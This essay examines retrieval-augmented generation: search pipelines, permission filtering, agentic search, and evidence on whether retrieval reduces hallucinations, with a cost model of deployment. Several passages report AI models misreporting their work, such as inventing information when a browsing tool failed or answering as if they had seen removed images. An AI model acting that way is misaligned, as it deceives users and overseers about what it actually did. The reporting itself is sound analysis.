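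BM25 scores and dot products are on different scales, so a common formula for merging the two result lists ignores the scores and gives each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. The only passage that mentions TS-999 might rank first in the keyword list and be missing from the embedding list, which gives it 1/61, or 0.016. A passage ranked 30th in both lists gets 2/90, or 0.022, and so ranks above the one that contains the answer.

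A reranker can correct this. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, describe the usual kind, a model that processes the question and a passage together and scores their relevance. An embedding summarises the passage before the user asks a question, so a reranker has a better chance of telling a rule about opened headphones from one about unopened goods. Reranking requires a separate computation for each passage while the user waits, so developers apply it only to the best candidates from the first search. Anthropic reranked 150 passages and kept 20. Reranking can't recover a passage that the first search missed.

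Anthropic tested these additions on code, fiction and scientific papers. It measured how often a relevant passage was missing from the top 20.

| Search method | Relevant passages missed |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 5.7% |
| Embeddings, with context added to each passage | 3.7% |
| The same, plus keyword search on the passages with context | 2.9% |
| The same, plus reranking | 1.9% |

Together the steps removed two thirds of the misses. The figures come from Anthropic, which was promoting the method alongside its own models, and they are averages for the best embedding model it tried. They also measure only retrieval. Anthropic says better retrieval leads directly to better answers, but a generator can still produce a wrong answer from the right passage.

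### Access permissions

The researchers' Wikipedia index was open to everyone, so none of the systems in the 2020 papers had to check who was asking. In a company, the finance team's files may be off limits even to an executive. The system has to leave out passages the user isn't allowed to read before it builds the prompt. Telling the generator to keep certain figures secret is a weak safeguard, because the figures are still in its prompt.

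Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes one way to do this for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product. When the software adds a document to the index, it also copies the list of people and groups who may open it. When someone asks a question, the search service checks their identity against these lists and leaves out any documents they may not see. Microsoft notes that without built-in support, developers have to write the filtering themselves, including the logic for groups that contain other groups, and adjust it whenever someone changes role.

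The copied permissions can go out of date, just as the shop's returns page did. Microsoft warns that if a manager removes an employee's access to a file, the search service does not apply the change until the index has received the new permissions. For SharePoint, some changes to a whole folder or site need an explicit refresh. If a company uses sensitivity labels to restrict documents and splits those documents into passages, its software must copy each document's label to every passage, or the service will not filter the passages.

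A company's filters can fail even in its own products. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft's workplace assistant summarised emails marked confidential despite customer rules meant to prevent this. Microsoft identified the bug on 21 January 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders and that Microsoft has deployed a fix.

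Permissions also affect accuracy. Two employees can ask the same question and get different answers because the system searches different documents for each of them. If one employee can't open the document that decides the answer, the generator receives only the next-best passages, and the prompt contains no sign that a better one exists.

### Instructions, thresholds and tests

A developer can use a sentence or two in the prompt to instruct the model to use only the passages, cite them and decline when they lack the answer. Without this instruction, nothing directs a general model to favor a weak passage over what its weights make likely. The index must also hold the name or page of each passage's source document so that readers can trace the citations. Microsoft notes that in classic RAG, the developer has to provide for this when designing the index.

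The same documentation claims that a company can fully constrain a model to its own content. A company can restrict the retrieved passages this way, but not the whole answer, because the generator can still complete a phrase from its weights, as in the Hemingway clue. A prompt does not remove that ability.

Developers can make a chatbot decline some questions without running the generator. Azure AI Search lets them set a minimum similarity score, and the chatbot can decline if no passage reaches it. In the headphone shop's example, a minimum of 0.7 would keep the returns passage, at 0.96, and discard the warranty passage, at 0.64. A high minimum makes the chatbot refuse questions it could have answered, while a low one lets weak passages through. No setting filters out a passage that is close to the question but contains the wrong rule.

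Tests show a developer which part of the system is failing. The shop could collect 100 questions from real customers and have someone mark the passage that answers each one. Suppose the retriever finds the right passage for 96 of them, but the complete system answers only 80 correctly. At least 16 of the 20 mistakes happened with the right passage in the prompt, so a better retriever could fix at most four. The shop should also include some questions that its pages do not answer. Otherwise a chatbot that always guesses will look as good as one that declines when it should, the flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in most benchmarks. The shop should rerun the tests after each change to the documents, the model or the instructions.

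### One question through an answer engine

Answer engines use many of the same parts, but on documents they do not control. Someone who has been asking about a fictional pair of headphones, the X200, might then type "Are they quieter than last year's, and can I return them once opened?" This would fail as a search query because it names neither the product nor the shop.

A language model therefore rewrites the question first. It uses the earlier conversation to replace "they" with "X200" and "last year's" with "X100", and splits the request into separate searches, perhaps for noise tests of the X200, noise tests of the X100 and the shop's returns policy. Microsoft describes the same step for company documents, and Google calls its version in AI Mode "query fan-out". If the rewritten question is wrong, the system can give the wrong answer even when every later step works correctly. If the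 model took "last year's" to mean the X150, the user would get a well-cited comparison with a product they had not asked about.

The software runs the searches at the same time, so three take little longer than one. It then merges the results, removes duplicates and chooses the pages to use. To choose them, the engine must judge which publishers to trust, which an enterprise chatbot can mostly avoid. A shop writes its own returns page, but anyone can publish a review of the X200, including its manufacturer. The engine extracts relevant passages from the chosen pages and puts them in a prompt, and the generator writes the answer with links. If the only noise tests the engine found used different methods, the generator may still compare their numbers as if they were equivalent, even though it cites each number correctly.

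With AI Overviews, Google also decides whether to answer at all. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe the feature as a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works with the company's ordinary search ranking and its database of facts. Google says it shows an overview only when this adds something to the normal results and it has high confidence in the quality. The researchers sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from a server in Virginia in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Users lose little when Google omits the overview, because they still get the list of links. When a company chatbot declines to answer, users get nothing comparable unless its developer has added a list of documents or a way to reach a person.

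Of the websites the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that Google selects sources for overviews with a mechanism separate from its ranking. But query rewriting could produce the same pattern. If Google runs several rewritten searches and ranks each in the ordinary way, some of the top pages for those searches won't be among the top results for the original query. Either way, a user can't reconstruct the evidence for an overview from the page of links below it.

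### Letting the model decide when to search again

Parallel searches work only if the system can write all of them in advance. If someone asks who runs the company that makes the noise-cancelling chip in the X200, for example, the system has to find the chip maker's name before it can search for who runs it.

To handle such questions, developers let the model request searches. The model writes either an answer or a search request in a set format. After a request, the software pauses the model, runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and lets the model continue. The first results might name the chip maker, and the model then writes a query about its chief executive. If it finds two conflicting names, it might search for a date. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost. Ram and colleagues' earlier software searched every four tokens, whether or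 not a search was needed, and they suggested searching only when a specialised model predicted a need. In the newer systems, the model that writes the answer also decides when to search.

Prompting alone can produce this behaviour, but developers can also train it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. For example, the model might attempt the chip question four times, searching as it goes, and get one point for each attempt that ends with the right name. If two attempts succeed, training adjusts the model's weights to make the queries and decisions in those two more probable and those in the other two less probable. Developers don't have to specify which searches were good. OpenAI's WebGPT was an early attempt to train a model to use a browser, and OpenAI later trained the model behind its deep research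 product by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks.

Reinforcement learning brings back part of the 2020 design that products had dropped. Like Lewis and Perez's training, it leaves the index unchanged and uses the result to change what the system searches for. But the queries are now ordinary words, so a developer can read them and follow the search.

The result also depends on how answers are scored. If only the final answer counts, a model that finds nothing useful but recalls the right answer from its weights gets full marks, although its answer is unsupported. A developer who wants supported answers has to reward support as well, for example by checking each claim against the cited page. As with benchmarks, the scoring must also penalize a wrong answer more than an abstention.

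Deep research products run this loop for minutes at a time and return a report with citations. The extra time lets them follow leads that a single round of searches would miss. It also lets an early mistake affect more of the research, because a wrong name in the second search can determine every later query.

Microsoft's agentic retrieval is a more limited design for company documents. A language model plans several searches from the question and the conversation, and the service runs them in parallel. InfoQ's *Azure AI Search Unveils Agentic Retrieval for Smarter Conversational AI* (2025) reports Microsoft's claim that this makes answers up to 40% more relevant than traditional RAG. That figure is a best case, and a relevant answer can still be false. The planning also takes time, whereas a classic search returns results in milliseconds. Microsoft nevertheless recommends agentic retrieval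 for new systems, although it labels the planning step a preview and advises against using preview features in production.

### Launches from 2022 to 2026

The first of these products followed within weeks of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022 without any web search.

| Date | Launch |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Perplexity, a start-up, releases its answer engine |
| February 2023 | Microsoft introduces Bing Chat, which combines an OpenAI model with its search engine |
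| March 2023 | OpenAI announces a browsing plugin for ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Google begins testing generated answers in search |
| November 2023 | Microsoft starts selling Microsoft 365 Copilot, which draws on a customer's emails and files, to large companies |
| May 2024 | Google introduces AI Overviews to users in the United States |
| October 2024 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT search |
| December 2024 | Google adds Deep Research to Gemini |
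| February 2025 | OpenAI and Perplexity launch their own deep research products |
| March 2025 | Google begins testing AI Mode, which replaces the list of links with a conversation, and opens it to all US users in May |
| May 2025 | Microsoft releases a public preview of agentic retrieval |

Perplexity launched before Ram and colleagues published their measurements, so their paper cannot have started the commercial use of retrieval, but their finding helps explain why the approach was practical. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing in July 2023 because users could get it to reproduce the full text of web pages, and brought it back that September.

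The later launches made retrieval an ordinary part of services that people already used. Xu and colleagues note that AI Overviews expanded from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. General assistants also began to search automatically when the model determined that a question needed it. By 2026 it was hard to tell chatbots from answer engines by product name, because the same service might answer one question without retrieval and the next from the web.

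### Whether long prompts or searching agents replace the pipeline

Some developers argue that the classic pipeline is becoming obsolete. It exists partly because early models could process only short texts. Ram and colleagues limited theirs to 1,024 tokens, while several companies now offer models that accept a million. A developer could put every document in the prompt and remove the splitting, embeddings, vector database and reranker, along with the mistakes each can introduce. Some also cite coding agents, which often find what they need by running plain text searches and opening files, as a programmer would, without an index of embeddings.

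The argument is strong for small collections. Anthropic advises developers with less than 200,000 tokens of documents, about 500 pages, to put everything in the prompt. Its prompt caching, which stores the processed text between questions, cuts the cost by up to 90%. At the full discount, 200,000 stored tokens cost about as much as 20,000 new ones. Twenty retrieved passages of 800 tokens each add up to 16,000 new tokens, so retrieval saves little money for a collection of that size.

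Retrieval compares better as the collection grows. Microsoft gives the example of a company with 10,000 pages of documentation. At 400 tokens a page, that is four million tokens, four times the limit of a model that accepts a million. Even if a model accepted them all, the stored text would cost as much per question as 400,000 new tokens, or 25 times the cost of the 20 passages. Frequent edits reduce the saving from storing text, because the system has to process everything after the change again.

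Cost is not the only argument against putting every document in the prompt. Such a prompt gives the generator material that some users may not be allowed to see, so the company would need a separate prompt for each set of permissions. Microsoft says that sending everything can also lower the quality of answers, and Anthropic warns that extra text can distract a model. The evidence is mixed. In Shuster and colleagues' tests, going from five passages to 25 more than doubled the hallucination rate of their best system. Anthropic, using much newer models, got better results with 20 passages than with five or ten. Models have clearly become better at handling more text, but 20 passages are far less text than a million tokens, and a result at one length is weak evidence about the other.

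Searching agents replace less of the pipeline than the argument implies. An agent that searches files for a word is still retrieving text and adding it to a prompt, and it can still miss the right passage when a user writes "PTO" and the files use "time off". Unlike a classic system, it can then try another word, but this takes more time and more calls to the model. Plain text search works better on code, where a function has the same name wherever it appears, than on policies that different departments wrote in different words. Microsoft's agentic retrieval keeps the split passages, the embeddings and the reranker, and uses a language model to plan the queries.

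The headphone shop has only a handful of help pages, so it could put all of them in every prompt and do without an index. A badly placed split could then no longer hide the 14-day rule, but the generator could still misread the rule, and an outdated page would still mislead the customer.

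## The view that retrieval made models more truthful

Proponents of this view claim that a model makes fewer false statements when its prompt includes relevant documents, and that people can find and correct more of the false statements that remain. They need not believe that retrieval eliminated hallucination.

In the impact statement of their 2020 paper, Lewis and Perez argued that retrieval would reduce hallucinations and offer "more control and interpretability". They attributed the control and interpretability to an index of ordinary text, which people can read and edit. They also checked whether their system retrieved the right articles. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, the top passage came from an article that annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. This measure did not show whether the passages themselves supported the system's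 verdicts.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, explain why truthfulness might matter beyond any one product. One system can make false statements to millions of people, and readers who cannot tell true statements from false will have to distrust both. Penalties for lying often depend on an intention to deceive, a test that is hard to apply to software. The researchers therefore propose standards based on whether a statement is true rather than whether it is honest, since judging honesty would require evaluators to work out what a model believes. No system can be right every time, so their standard would rule out "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

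Evans and colleagues list retrieval from trusted sources as one way to improve truthfulness, along with filtering the training text and training on human feedback. Retrieval suits a negligence standard because a system that can fetch a current page should be able to recognise an outdated claim. Evaluators can also start from the citations when they check a claim.

How truthful a model with retrieval is depends heavily on who chooses its trusted sources. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take control of the mechanisms for judging truthfulness, and the same could happen to a list of approved sources. Searching the open web requires no list but brings in other people's errors. GPT-3 repeated common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and many web pages repeat them too.

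### The same model with and without browsing

The human evaluations of 2020 and 2021 favoured retrieval by wide margins, but they tested small models that are now out of date. Comparing newer products with older ones does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because developers change the model at the same time. A better test is to ask one model the same questions with search on and off.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing published at launch, describes such a comparison. OpenAI used two public sets of prompts. LongFact covers broad concepts and specific objects, such as people and places, and requires detailed answers. FActScore requires biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, and another copy of o3 checked them on the web, ten at a time. Two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average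 Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the percentage of claims that were wrong.

| Model | Subject | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Specific objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Broad concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3 | Specific objects | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| o3 | Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% |
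| o4-mini | Broad concepts | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| o4-mini | Specific objects | 9.6% | 4.1% |
| o4-mini | Biographies | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Browsing cut errors in biographies by about three quarters or more for all three models. Biographies should benefit most because they are full of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Browsing helped much less with explanations of broad concepts, and o4-mini's error rate on them rose. That rise is small enough to be noise, but it is no evidence that browsing helps with questions a model already answers well.

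The table also shows that much of the improvement came from something other than retrieval. On all three subjects, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it. OpenAI says it worked both on training the models to browse effectively and on reducing hallucinations when they answer from their own knowledge. Because of that second effort, retrieval can't be credited with the whole difference between an old chatbot and a new one.

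The checking method may favour browsing, because the browsing model can copy a mistake from a popular web page and the checker can then find the same page and approve the claim. Error rates per claim also make whole answers look more reliable than they are. In a biography with 30 claims, an error rate of 3.7% would leave at least one mistake in about 68% of biographies if errors were independent, and a rate of 1.0% would leave one in about 26%. Errors tend to cluster, so the real percentages would probably be lower. Even so, the drop from 3.7% to 1.0% is a large gain for someone who reads the whole answer.

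Error rates on benchmark questions do not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI also tested prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, using a different automated checker. According to *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Four months later, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate with browsing below 1% in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events. Neither result measures how much browsing contributed to accuracy.

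Other figures cover only models without search. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong without web access. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, reports that Google's internal testing found Gemini 3 hallucinating 28% of the time without Google Search. Sims does not name the test, so the figure can't be compared with a score for Google's search answers to calculate how much search helps. Human Progress quotes the researcher Asai as saying that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, about half GPT-4o's rate. Error rates that high leave a lot of room for retrieval to help, particularly with citations, which a system with search can copy from a real page.

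### When the passages do not contain the answer

OpenAI's averages combine searches that found the answer with searches that did not. Joren, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google, separated the two in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They call the retrieved text, or context, sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

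Sufficiency is a stricter standard than relevance. For the customer who opened her headphones 20 days ago, the shop's 30-day rule for unopened goods is relevant but insufficient, because she needs the rule for opened ones. But the definition does not require the answer to be true, so an outdated returns page that states the old limit for opened headphones still counts as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition to about 1,450 questions from three tests. On a trial set of 115 questions, it agreed with human labels 93% of the time. FreshQA asks about facts that change over time. Although it supplies hand-picked web pages, the context was sufficient for only 77.4% of its questions. The share was 44.6% for Musique, whose questions require linking two to four facts, and similar for HotPotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, some of which also need several facts.

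They give the most complete figures with and without passages for Mistral 7B, a small model whose weights are public.

| Test | Passages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotPotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotPotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On HotPotQA, retrieval did what its supporters claim: correct answers rose and wrong answers fell by about 16 points. The Musique result is harder to interpret because correct answers more than quadrupled, but wrong answers hardly fell, since the model also abstained much less. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 91% to 67%. A user asking the same questions would therefore get almost as many false answers as before, although any given answer would be much more likely to be true.

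Joren and colleagues report that the large commercial models of 2024 also abstained less when given retrieved passages. Abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. These percentages probably cover only part of the questions, because the paper's other results imply that Claude answered more than half the questions correctly on each of the three tests and so could not have abstained on 52% of them.

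Fewer abstentions can be an improvement, since a system that declines every question, as Gemini did on FreshQA without passages, is useless. They are a problem when the model gives wrong answers instead. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the paper's authors, reports that Google's smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. That comparison exaggerates the effect if, as in the paper's charts, the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient passages, which may well be harder.

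The 115 questions with human labels allow a cleaner look at what models do with good and bad passages.

| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 27B | Sufficient | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
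| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 27B | Insufficient | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Every model abstained at least half the time when the context was insufficient, so the paper's general finding that models hallucinate more than they abstain does not hold for this set. But when Gemini answered, it was wrong about four times out of five. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so each one counts for about two percentage points. This makes the ranking of the models uncertain, but the gap in results between good and bad passages is too large to be chance.

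Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, which is plausible. A model trained to admit ignorance may well decline to answer when the prompt contains no passages, but the shop's rule for unopened goods supplies "30 days", which looks like an answer.

Models also answered correctly on 35% to 62% of the questions that lacked sufficient context in the three main tests, by the paper's count. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In others, the model filled a gap from its weights. One question asked which role an actress from a particular film had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages named the film's actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so a reader who opened the cited page to check a correct answer would not find the role there. Readers therefore cannot confirm every correct answer from the cited sources.

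### When the passage contradicts the model's knowledge

A passage can also mislead a model that would have been right without it. When the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, the generator doesn't verify which is correct. It tends to follow the prompt, so a false passage can override a fact it learned, just as the shop's 14-day rule overrides the 30-day limit common in the training text. Instructing the model to rely on the passages strengthens this tendency.

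Joren and colleagues cite experiments on such conflicts. Xie and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, or had a language model write a passage supporting the wrong name. Wu and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval and found that changes to the retrieved text could lead it to a wrong answer. If a model already has the right answer, retrieval can add a source, but it can't make the answer more correct and may make it wrong. These experiments show that this can happen, but they don't measure how common it is in practice, which depends on how often a system retrieves a false page about something the model has right.

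Telling models to rely on their weights instead would not solve the problem. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of asking how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. A model trained on older text would probably answer eight, so in this case it should use the retrieved passage. The right choice depends on which source is newer and more reliable, but that information may be missing from both the weights and an undated passage.

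### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, but this would also discard correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' tests on Musique, the GPT model correctly answered 61.4% of the questions with insufficient context.

They therefore combined a smaller model's judgement of whether the context is sufficient with the answering model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. A simple statistical model uses both to predict whether the answer is a hallucination, and the system withholds any answer whose predicted risk is above a limit the developer sets. A medical service could set a strict limit and answer fewer questions.

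Adding the sufficiency signal to the model's confidence raised accuracy on the questions answered by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases. For Gemini on HotPotQA, the gain was just over five points when the system answered about 70% of the questions, or about three or four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked. For Gemma on Musique, where accuracy was only 18.4%, the signal made no improvement. The method helps modestly, but it does not address false passages, which can count as sufficient.

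Training a model to abstain gave mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral on 2,000 examples, in some versions replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". On Musique, wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75% in those versions, and abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2% or less. This is weak evidence against the approach in general, because the training was unstable and the researchers kept whichever version of the model gave the most correct answers, with no credit for abstaining.

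OpenAI had more success with a related problem. It gave models questions that required browsing, made the browsing tool fail, and measured how often the responses misrepresented what had happened, for example by inventing information. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting that it could not complete such tasks. OpenAI later reported slightly lower rates of 9.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A model can detect a failed tool more easily than a missing fact in a relevant page, so these rates may understate the problem with insufficient passages.

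In the same update, OpenAI reported that when it removed images and then asked about them, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered as if it had seen them in 54% of cases. The rate was 88.8% when the prompt imposed a strict format, such as giving only an integer. Developers who require a chatbot to fill in a fixed form should therefore include a "not found" option.

Another approach is to search again instead of abstaining. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a language model compares the retrieved text and a draft answer with the question, lists what is missing and requests a new search for it. One test question asks which of the two most watched television season finales ran longer, and by how much. If the first search identifies the finales but not their running times, the model requests a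 search for the times.

Google reports that this system answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four document collections, and that it raised accuracy by up to 34% over standard RAG. Google sells the product, and its comparison has no condition without retrieval. It also counts only correct answers, so the remaining 9.9% could have been false statements or abstentions. In the television example, the standard system had said that it could not find the running times, so giving the right answer made the product more useful but did not remove a falsehood.

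### Which questions benefit

The gain is well established for specific facts about people, places and events that reliable public pages cover, particularly where the knowledge stored in a model's weights is incomplete or out of date. It is clearest in biographies, and Lewis and Perez had already shown it for changes of office by swapping indexes. The result holds across several models, although much of the recent evidence comes from OpenAI's own figures.

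For broad explanations that a current model already gets right, the measured gain from retrieval is a fraction of a percentage point, and a bad source could cancel it. Retrieval produces more correct answers to questions that need several linked facts, but Mistral's results on Musique show that the number of false answers can stay almost the same. Retrieval has not been shown to improve truthfulness when the answer is missing from the collection, and it may reduce truthfulness if the model stops abstaining. When the retrieved page is wrong and the model would have been right without it, retrieval makes the answer worse.

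None of these tests used a company's private documents, which many enterprise chatbots are built to search. Retrieval makes true answers about such documents more likely, but it also lets the model do a job it could not do before.

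## The view that retrieval mainly widened what could be deployed

People who hold this view can accept that retrieval made individual answers more accurate. They argue that it mainly let companies deploy systems that had been too unreliable to use. A shop won't use a chatbot that makes too many mistakes, so no customer gets a false answer from it. If retrieval makes the chatbot good enough to use, it answers thousands of questions and gets some of them wrong. More false statements may then reach people, even though each answer is more likely to be true.

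On this view, errors kept language models out of paid work until retrieval lowered the error rate to a level buyers would tolerate. Retrieval also gave models access to private and current documents, which made possible uses that no closed-book model could serve, however accurate it was.

Some evidence suggests that errors worried buyers. *RAG Emerges as the Connective Tissue of Enterprise AI*, an article about a survey in the database trade magazine DBTA, lists companies' concerns as hallucinations, bias, data security, "black-box" decisions and outdated information. Many of the companies were exploring RAG to connect their databases to a language model. Retrieval directly addresses hallucinations and outdated information, but it can make data security harder, as the failures of Microsoft's permission filters showed.

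However, errors did not keep models out of use altogether. ChatGPT attracted a huge audience in its first months without any web search. Someone who asks for a draft email reads it before sending it, so a mistake does little harm. The claim is more plausible for work in which mistakes have serious consequences and nobody checks the answer.

### The error rate at which a system pays

A simple model makes the link between accuracy and use more precise. Let *v* be what a right answer is worth to a company, *L* what a wrong one costs it, and *e* the share of answers that are wrong. Using the system pays when the average answer is worth more than nothing:

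```
(1 − e) × v − e × L > 0,   which means   e < v / (v + L)
```

If a company gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 9 from a wrong one, it breaks even at an error rate of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A chatbot with a 30% error rate gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones per thousand questions. The company would gain 700 points and lose 2,700, so it doesn't deploy the chatbot. If retrieval cuts the error rate to 8%, the company would gain 920 points and lose 720, so it does. Deployment raises the number of wrong answers the chatbot gives users from zero to 80 per thousand questions.

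Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for benchmarks that uses the same arithmetic, with *v* equal to one point and *L* equal to the nine-point penalty at a threshold of 90%.

The rise from zero depends on the chatbot having only one use. In practice, a model that is too unreliable for one job may already be doing another. The table shows four invented uses, each with 1,000 questions and a value of 1 for each right answer.

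| Use | Cost of a wrong answer | Error rate below which it pays | Wrong answers from a 30% system | Wrong answers from an 8% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a file for a colleague | 1 | 50% | 300 | 80 |
| Comparing products for a buyer | 4 | 20% | Not in use | 80 |
| Telling customers the refund rules | 9 | 10% | Not in use | 80 |
| Advising on drug doses | 99 | 1% | Not in use | Not in use |

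In this example, the total number of wrong answers falls from 300 to 240, although the system now does three jobs instead of one. The error rate falls by a factor of 3.75, so the total would rise only if the number of questions grew by more than that. But the harm from wrong answers rises from 300 to 1,120, because the new ones occur in jobs where a mistake matters more. The value of the right answers rises from 700 to 2,760, so the companies still have a large net gain.

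A company deciding whether to use a chatbot counts the costs it has to bear, but its customers may bear most of the cost of errors. Suppose a correct answer about refunds is worth 1 to a shop, and a wrong answer costs 9, of which the shop pays 3 and the customer 6. The shop then gains from the chatbot as long as the error rate is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. At an error rate of 20%, the shop gains an average of 0.2 per answer, while the shop and its customers together lose 1.0. Such uses are a stronger reason for concern than the number of errors alone, because they make money for the company while doing more harm than good.

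### Checking, running costs and abstention

The model leaves out people who check the answers. Suppose a checker costs 0.2 per answer and catches 90% of the mistakes, while a right answer is still worth 1 and an uncaught mistake costs 9. Even the system with a 30% error rate then makes a net gain of 0.23 per answer (0.7 − 0.27 − 0.2). A company that can afford a checker may therefore not need retrieval before it deploys a system.

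Greater accuracy can also lead a company to stop checking. At an error rate of 8%, the checker is worth the money, and only 8 mistakes per thousand answers reach customers. If the error rate falls to 2%, the company saves more by dismissing the checker than it loses from the extra mistakes, but all 20 mistakes per thousand now reach customers. Whether companies behave this way is an empirical question, but the example shows that the system's error rate alone does not determine how many false answers people receive.

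Running costs lower the limit. If each answer costs *k* to produce, the system is profitable when the error rate is below (*v* − *k*)/(*v* + *L*). With *v* at 1, *L* at 9 and *k* at 0.3, the limit falls from 10% to 7%, and the system with an 8% error rate is no longer profitable. Retrieval adds to *k* because the system has to search an index and process a longer prompt, so retrieval must reduce errors enough to cover that added cost.

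Abstention changes the result more. With an average error rate of 8%, the rates for individual questions may still differ widely. Suppose 900 of the thousand questions are easy, with an error rate of 4%, and the other 100 are hard, with a rate of 44%. The system makes 36 mistakes on the easy questions and 44 on the hard ones. If it declined all the hard ones, the company's gain would rise from 200 to 540, and wrong answers would fall from 80 to 36. A company with such a system has a financial reason to make it decline more questions, provided it can identify the hard ones.

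The right threshold for declining to answer depends on *L*, which differs between customers. Kalai and colleagues argue that one model can be the best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold, but that otherwise no single model will suit everyone unless it is always right. Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that reward right answers, penalise wrong ones and allow abstention, but build one fixed attitude to risk into the model. Wu and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt and reported that their model did not learn to adjust its behaviour to it. The 2026 paper presents a training method intended to fix this. If the method works outside the researchers' own tests, a company could adjust its chatbot's caution without retraining it or adding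 a separate rule for when to withhold an answer.

### Whether retrieval crossed the limit

Measured error rates partly support the claim that retrieval made useless systems usable. In OpenAI's tests on biographies, browsing cut the error rates of both o3 and o4-mini from far above a 10% limit to well below it. But gpt-5-thinking was already below 10% without browsing, so its improvement would matter only to buyers with much stricter limits. In Joren and colleagues' tests on questions that require several facts, about two thirds of Mistral's answers were still wrong with retrieval, which is too many for any of the uses in the table.

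These are also the wrong tests for an argument about decisions that companies began to make in 2023. OpenAI counted false claims, while a buyer cares whether the whole answer is right, and it tested models from 2025, after the main products had launched. A proper test would compare the error rates of the models available in 2023, with and without retrieval, on the companies' own questions. The argument is plausible for those weaker models, but it is inferred from benchmarks rather than from evidence of why companies bought the products.

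### Documents that the model has never seen

The argument from access needs much less evidence about accuracy. A closed-book model cannot answer an employee who asks what her team decided in last week's meeting, so retrieval makes the question answerable.

Many of these uses can also tolerate high error rates. If the chatbot points the employee to the wrong set of minutes, she notices and loses a minute or two. With *L* equal to *v*, the system is worth using at any error rate below 50%. A company can therefore benefit from using a chatbot to search its own files even if that chatbot would be far too unreliable to advise the public. In such cases, retrieval can spread without the models becoming especially truthful.

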